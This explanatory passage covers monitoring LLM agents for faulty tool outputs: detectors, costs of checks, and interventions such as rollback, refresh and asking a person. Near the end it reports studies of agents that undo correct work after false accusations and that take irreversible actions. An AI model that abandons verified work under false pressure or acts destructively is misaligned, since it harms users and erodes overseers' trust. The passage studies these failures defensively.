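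When Mousist added stripes to the images, the monitor raised alarms for three classes, all of which had become less accurate. For ice and snow, the average error grew from 2.7 to 20.3 percentage points. The monitor raised no alarm for clouds, although their error grew from 12.8 to 15.0 points. When Mousist blurred the images instead, ice and snow again triggered an alarm, but their error fell slightly. The images came from only 15 scenes, so these results are preliminary. Mousist notes that the method can also fail when all six answers share the same error.

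### Code that decides what counts as evidence

EvoBelief learns rules about its environment, such as the need to stand at the open fridge to cool an object. Before each action, a language model predicts the result. In three of the four test environments, the model then reports whether the prediction matched and must cite the part of the real observation that supports its answer. Ordinary code decides whether the report counts as evidence. In ALFWorld, the fourth environment, code also compares the prediction with the observation.

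The code applies several conditions:

- A failure of the connection or the program's interface doesn't count as evidence about the environment.
- The event that suggested a rule can't be enough to confirm it.
- A rule meant for reuse needs support from at least two episodes and two different objects. At least one of these cases must be independent of any decision the rule influenced.
- For competing explanations, the system fixes each one's prediction before the test, so the model can't adjust it afterwards.

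Without extra memory of past episodes, EvoBelief raised the success rate in ALFWorld from 43 to 66 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45 to 76 percent with GPT-5.4, relative to a comparison system that used the same model and predictions but no learned rules. In two sets of puzzles where the key that opened the door changed without warning, EvoBelief succeeded in 95 and 82 percent of episodes after the change, while the comparison system solved none.

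EvoBelief, however, assumes that observations are true. If a tool began to report false results consistently, the code would count them as evidence and the system could revise correct rules to fit them, just as other adaptive predictors adjust to a persistent fault. A tool checker could still divide the work as EvoBelief does. The shop's program could record the model's forecast and its range before calling the inventory tool, compare the numbers itself, and update the forecasting method only with counts confirmed by hand.

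### Other ways to predict an output

For many numerical outputs, a formula or a small statistical model gives a narrower forecast than a language model relying on general knowledge. The table applies the delay formula, with assumed spreads, to a tool that adds 9 pieces to every stock count.

| Predictor | Spread (pieces) | Mornings until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that knows only the shelf's capacity | 50 | about 430 |
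| Average of three such models, error correlation 0.77 | 46 | about 360 |
| Last hand count minus usual sales | 5 | about 4 |
| Last hand count minus sales recorded by the till | 2 | 1 |

A language model given the hand count and the till's records could make the same forecast as the last row, but a program can do the subtraction without a model. A forecast based on usual sales will be wrong when demand changes, and one based on the till's records will be wrong if someone falsifies them.

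*Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) shows that a simple predictor can work well in a sequential detector. The predictor is an extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear motion. It tracks a moving object, and its errors feed into a CUSUM. The detector consistently caught a manoeuvre, after about 20.5 steps on average, with no false alarms in the test. The manoeuvre was a real change in the object's motion, so the test doesn't show that the detector can distinguish such a change from a faulty sensor.

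A separate model trained on healthy runs can also handle text. Dubey reports that such monitors need only microseconds per step, whereas having a second language model judge every step costs more than running the agent itself. These small monitors are weak at detecting false content, so they can't replace fact-checking.

Rules are useful when the call limits what a correct result can be. For example, a request for product 7 should return a record for product 7. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a program that takes such rules from normal runs or from a tool's published schema and checks each result against them, without a forecast from a language model. Rules taken from past runs can repeat the faults of those runs, and a record for product 7 with a wrong count would still pass the rule in this example.

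Physical laws can provide a check that doesn't depend on past outputs. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs a mass spectrometer that measures a sample's composition by removing material from its surface with a beam. Before the run, the researchers fixed four predictions and the limits for passing them. For one, they compared the agent's estimates of how fast the beam removed material with separate, sealed measurements from an atomic force microscope. Another used conservation of mass. These checks can expose results that agree with one another but are physically wrong.

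## What should happen after an alarm?

After an alarm, an agent can repeat the call, ask another source, go back to an earlier step, stop, or ask a person. Each response takes time and can disrupt a run that was going well, so responding helps only if the alarm is likely enough to be right and the response can repair the fault.

### Five responses

| Response | When it works | Cost if the alarm was false |
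|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | The fault is temporary | A little time |
| Ask another source | The source doesn't share the fault | The price of the second source |
| Go back to an earlier step | Nothing irreversible has happened yet | Repeated work, perhaps with a worse result |
| Stop | Doing nothing is safer than acting on a wrong output | An unfinished task |
| Ask a person | The person can find out the truth | The person's time, and perhaps less attention to later alarms |

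A missed fault is as harmful as the wrong decision it causes, which for the shop means an empty shelf or 100 surplus pieces. Stopping isn't a safe default here, because an agent that stops on Friday places no order, which is what the person who tampered with the count wanted.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested whether agents choose a suitable response. They injected temporary and permanent faults into tasks built from 270 simulated tools. An agent recovered if it retried after a temporary fault, found another route around a permanent one, or gave up when no other route existed. These are average recovery rates for nine models whose prompts warned of tool failures and listed ways to recover:

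| Fault | Temporary (%) | Permanent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81 | 38 |
| Silent error | 28 | 18 |

The warning made a large difference for some models. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed 43 percent of tasks with a temporary silent fault, up from 7 percent under the standard prompt, and 34 percent of tasks with a permanent one, up from 9 percent.

The type of alarm suggests how long the fault has lasted. A failed format check concerns a single output, so one retry is reasonable. A CUSUM alarm usually means that several outputs have looked wrong, so calling the same tool again will probably return another bad output.

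### When is a check worth its price?

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model this decision. Their tool switches at random between a healthy and a degraded state. The agent can't see the state, but at every step it sees a noisy signal, such as whether two results match. It keeps a probability b that the tool is degraded and first adjusts it for a possible switch since the last step:

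b̄ = b(1 − β) + (1 − b)α

Here α is the chance that a healthy tool degrades and β the chance that a degraded one recovers. The agent then applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new signal:

b′ / (1 − b′) = b̄ / (1 − b̄) × P(signal | degraded) / P(signal | healthy)

The new probability, b, determines which check the agent runs. The simulations assign a loss of 10 units to an undetected error, 0.35 to a test that relies on the tool itself, 0.7 to an independent reviewer, and 1.5 to a robust check that repeats the work. The test that relies on the tool loses four-fifths of its power when the tool is degraded. The best rule is to use that test when b is below about 0.345 and the robust check when b is higher.

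The agent therefore switches long before it is sure that the tool is degraded. The robust check costs 1.15 more than the cheap test. The chance of an error that a check could catch is 0.322, so the expected loss from such errors is 3.22. The robust check is worth the extra cost if it catches at least 36 percentage points more of those errors than the cheap test does (1.15/3.22). In the shop, the cheap test might be a dashboard that reads the same database, and the robust check a hand count.

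Anand and Singh also measured how quickly the agent recognises a degraded tool. When mismatches occurred on 30 percent of calls to a degraded tool and 2 percent of calls to a healthy one, b took 5.1 observations on average to rise from 50 to 90 percent. The median was 3. The CUSUM with the same failure rates took about 12 calls, but it had to collect far more evidence. Going from 50 to 90 percent raises the odds from 1 to 9, which requires

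ln 9 = 2.2

units of evidence, compared with the CUSUM's threshold of 6.91. One mismatch supplies 2.71, so a mismatch in either of the first two observations is enough. If both observations match, which happens 49 percent of the time, the agent usually needs two mismatches. Each takes 3.3 observations on average, which gives a delay of about 3.3 + 0.49 × 3.3 = 5.0.

Starting at even odds means assuming that the tool is degraded half the time. An agent that started at 1 percent would need ln(9 × 99) = 6.8 units to reach 90 percent, almost as many as the CUSUM needs. Anand and Singh didn't measure false alarms either. With even starting odds, the probability would rise above 90 percent within two observations for about 4 percent of healthy tools, because a single chance mismatch is enough.

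In another simulation, where mismatches occurred on 90 percent of calls to a degraded tool, choosing checks by this rule left 13.7 percent of outputs wrong, compared with 18.3 percent for the best fixed mix of checks with the same budget. The advantage disappeared when the signal carried no information. All these prices and rates are invented, and the model assumes that the agent learns nothing about the tool's state from a check. A real hand count would show whether the inventory tool was wrong, so it can be worth doing earlier than this rule suggests.

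### How accurate warnings can make agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a monitor interrupts an agent. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from each step whether the run would fail. The critic predicted failure well on new tasks, with an AUC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its context.

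The table shows success rates without interruptions and the range for four versions of the system. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that need web browsing and other tools.

| Benchmark | Model | No interruptions (%) | With interruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7–54.7 |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7–70.3 |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7–38.5 |
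| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9–14.5 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3–31.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2–16.7 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9–8.6 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4–15.8 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3–16.6 |

A critic with a high AUC can still interrupt successful runs. The system allowed at most three interruptions per task, and MiniMax received 2.7 on average. All the observed harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded almost immediately. In one case, Qwen already had the answer to a question about which star of the series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic's warning led it to search, the search triggered another warning, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

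Better predictions would have helped only a little. Interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would have raised success by 4 to 8 points, while running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. On HotpotQA with Qwen, interrupting at random as often as the critic did gave a success rate of 49 percent, compared with 51 percent for the critic in the same test and 57 percent with no interruptions.

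Vasudev and colleagues give a condition for when interruptions help. Let p be the share of runs that fail without them, r the share of those failures that they rescue, and d the share of successful runs that they ruin. Success then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive when

p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was 12 percent and d was 56 percent, so the break-even failure rate was 82 percent. The agent failed 89 percent of the time, so the condition predicted a gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points.

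The condition is true by arithmetic for any set of runs with all three rates measured. Whether rates from a pilot carry over to later tasks needs testing, and the evidence that they do is thin. The success rate was near 11 percent, so each pass through the pilot contained only about five successful runs from which to estimate d. The paper's pooled counts for HotpotQA and GAIA also conflict with its main results. For GLM, the counts show 58 rescues and 13 ruined runs, which would be a clear gain, but no version of the system raised GLM's success rate on either benchmark.

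### A break-even example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the shop's agent makes 100 stock decisions, and 20 would be wrong without any intervention. The intervention undoes the decision and has the agent start again. It corrects 40 percent of the wrong decisions and spoils 15 percent of the right ones. The break-even failure rate is

0.15 / (0.40 + 0.15) = 27 percent

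Intervening every time would correct 8 decisions and spoil 12, leaving the shop worse off. If a monitor raises an alarm for half of the wrong decisions and 5 percent of the right ones, it raises 10 correct alarms and 4 false ones, so 71 percent of the flagged decisions are wrong. If the intervention corrects and spoils flagged decisions at the same rates as before, intervening only after an alarm would correct 4 decisions and spoil 0.6 on average.

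A less selective monitor can turn this gain into a loss. If it flagged 40 percent of the right decisions, only 10 of its 42 alarms (24 percent) would be correct, which is below break-even.

The costs of the two kinds of error also matter. If spoiling a right decision costs five times as much as leaving a wrong one in place, d counts five times and the break-even rate becomes

(5 × 0.15) / (0.40 + 5 × 0.15) = 65 percent

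The first monitor would still be worth acting on, but only just.

### Waiting or looking again

Waiting a few steps is also an option, since agents correct many errors themselves. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents that used websites and desktop applications. The agents resolved 725 without help, typically within two or three steps. Most of the rest stayed unresolved until the run ended, so a monitor could wait briefly and then act. But the errors studied were largely the agents' own mistakes, such as typing in the wrong field, which the next screen often reveals. An agent that accepts a false stock count from a tool may never see anything that contradicts it.

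Duan and colleagues also trained a system to predict which errors an agent wouldn't resolve. The system identified 59 to 75 percent of them, depending on the agent's model. They didn't test whether intervening in those cases would have improved the results.

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an intervention for outdated information. They ran an agent based on Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld tasks and, a quarter of the way through, replaced one observation with the one from two actions earlier. They then continued each run from that point twice, once normally and once with a refresh, an extra "look" action that returns the current observation. Because everything else was identical, any difference in outcome came from the refresh.

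| Observation before the refresh | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures | Change in success (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2 | 6 | −3.8 | −9.4 to 0.9 |
| Two steps old | 17 | 10 | +6.6 | −2.8 to 16.0 |

These figures cover 106 tasks. Refreshing seems to help when the observation is old and harm when it is current, but both intervals include zero. In a second set of 100 tasks, the changes were 4 points and 0, respectively. By the table's estimates, refreshing after every alarm would help on average if more than about 36 percent (3.8/(3.8 + 6.6)) of the alarms were correct.

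The new information wasn't the main reason refreshing helped. In another set of tasks, a refresh four actions after the old observation rescued ten runs. When the researchers performed the same look action but hid its result from the agent, eight of those ten runs still succeeded. Telling the agent to reconsider its plan without looking had almost no overall effect. Perhaps any extra step in the history can push a stuck agent onto a different path, which would also explain how a refresh can make a run fail when it was going well.

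Xiao and colleagues then trained a program to decide when to refresh. It estimates the chance that the observation is wrong, and the agent's chances of success with and without a refresh. In 300 new test runs, it raised success from 70.3 to 73.3 percent, rescuing 11 runs and harming 2. It never refreshed a run whose observations were correct. With observations two steps old, success rose from 60.0 to 69.3 percent. An ordinary error detector that refreshed about as often raised overall success by 2 points, and chance could explain the difference between the two methods.

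### Going back to an earlier step

Rolling back worked much better in Dubey's repair experiment, where the alarms came from checks that recomputed the agent's totals and confirmed that it had made the required calls. After an alarm, the system returned to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and reran the rest. The table shows how many of 55 wrong runs each version repaired, averaged over three repetitions.

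| What the agent was told after the rollback | Runs repaired (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| Use the calculator | 28 |
| Check your work again | 36 |
| Which check failed, with the values | 36 |
| Which check failed, without the values | 45 |

The 16 percent is what a second attempt achieves by luck. After correction for testing five versions, only the best version's advantage over it remains statistically significant. Across all 120 runs, that version raised success from 52 to 73 percent, using about one extra model call per run. It broke no correct runs because the checks had flagged none of them. This made d zero in the break-even condition, so intervening could not lower the success rate.

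These repairs fixed the agent's own mistakes. When the tool itself was broken, a retry couldn't help, so Dubey's system passed such cases on instead of repairing them. An agent that rolls back after a tool fault therefore needs a different source for its second attempt.

A rollback also needs to go back to when the bad outputs began. If a CUSUM takes 12 calls to raise an alarm, undoing only the last action leaves 11 bad outputs in the agent's context. The last time the sum was zero is a natural estimate of when they began. The agent should discard everything it has read from the tool since then, along with any conclusions it drew from those readings.

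### Actions that can't be undone

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) gives an explicit rule for choosing between rolling back and asking a person. Its system looks for the step where the agent began to stray from its task, and for any changes the agent has made to data since then. If there are none, the system rolls the agent back to just before that step. If any change is irreversible or unrelated to the task, the system asks a person.

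It is better to intervene before such a change. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a program that checks each tool result before the agent receives it and chooses the least disruptive response. The program reacts most readily when the agent is about to do something destructive and least readily when it is only gathering information.

An alarm can cause damage if the agent believes it too easily. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that undo correct work after someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. Requiring the agent to find new evidence that others can check before reversing verified work reduced the severity of false confessions by about 57 percent. A second remedy blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. It left more false confessions than the first remedy did but cut excessive corrections by about 72 percent.

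An alarm message for the shop's agent should therefore say that the count and the till's records disagree, not that the count is wrong. A gate could also hold a suspicious order until someone counts the shelf. But most of the faults in the shop's week do harm by preventing an order, so there is nothing for the gate to hold. For those faults, the alarm itself has to trigger the hand count.
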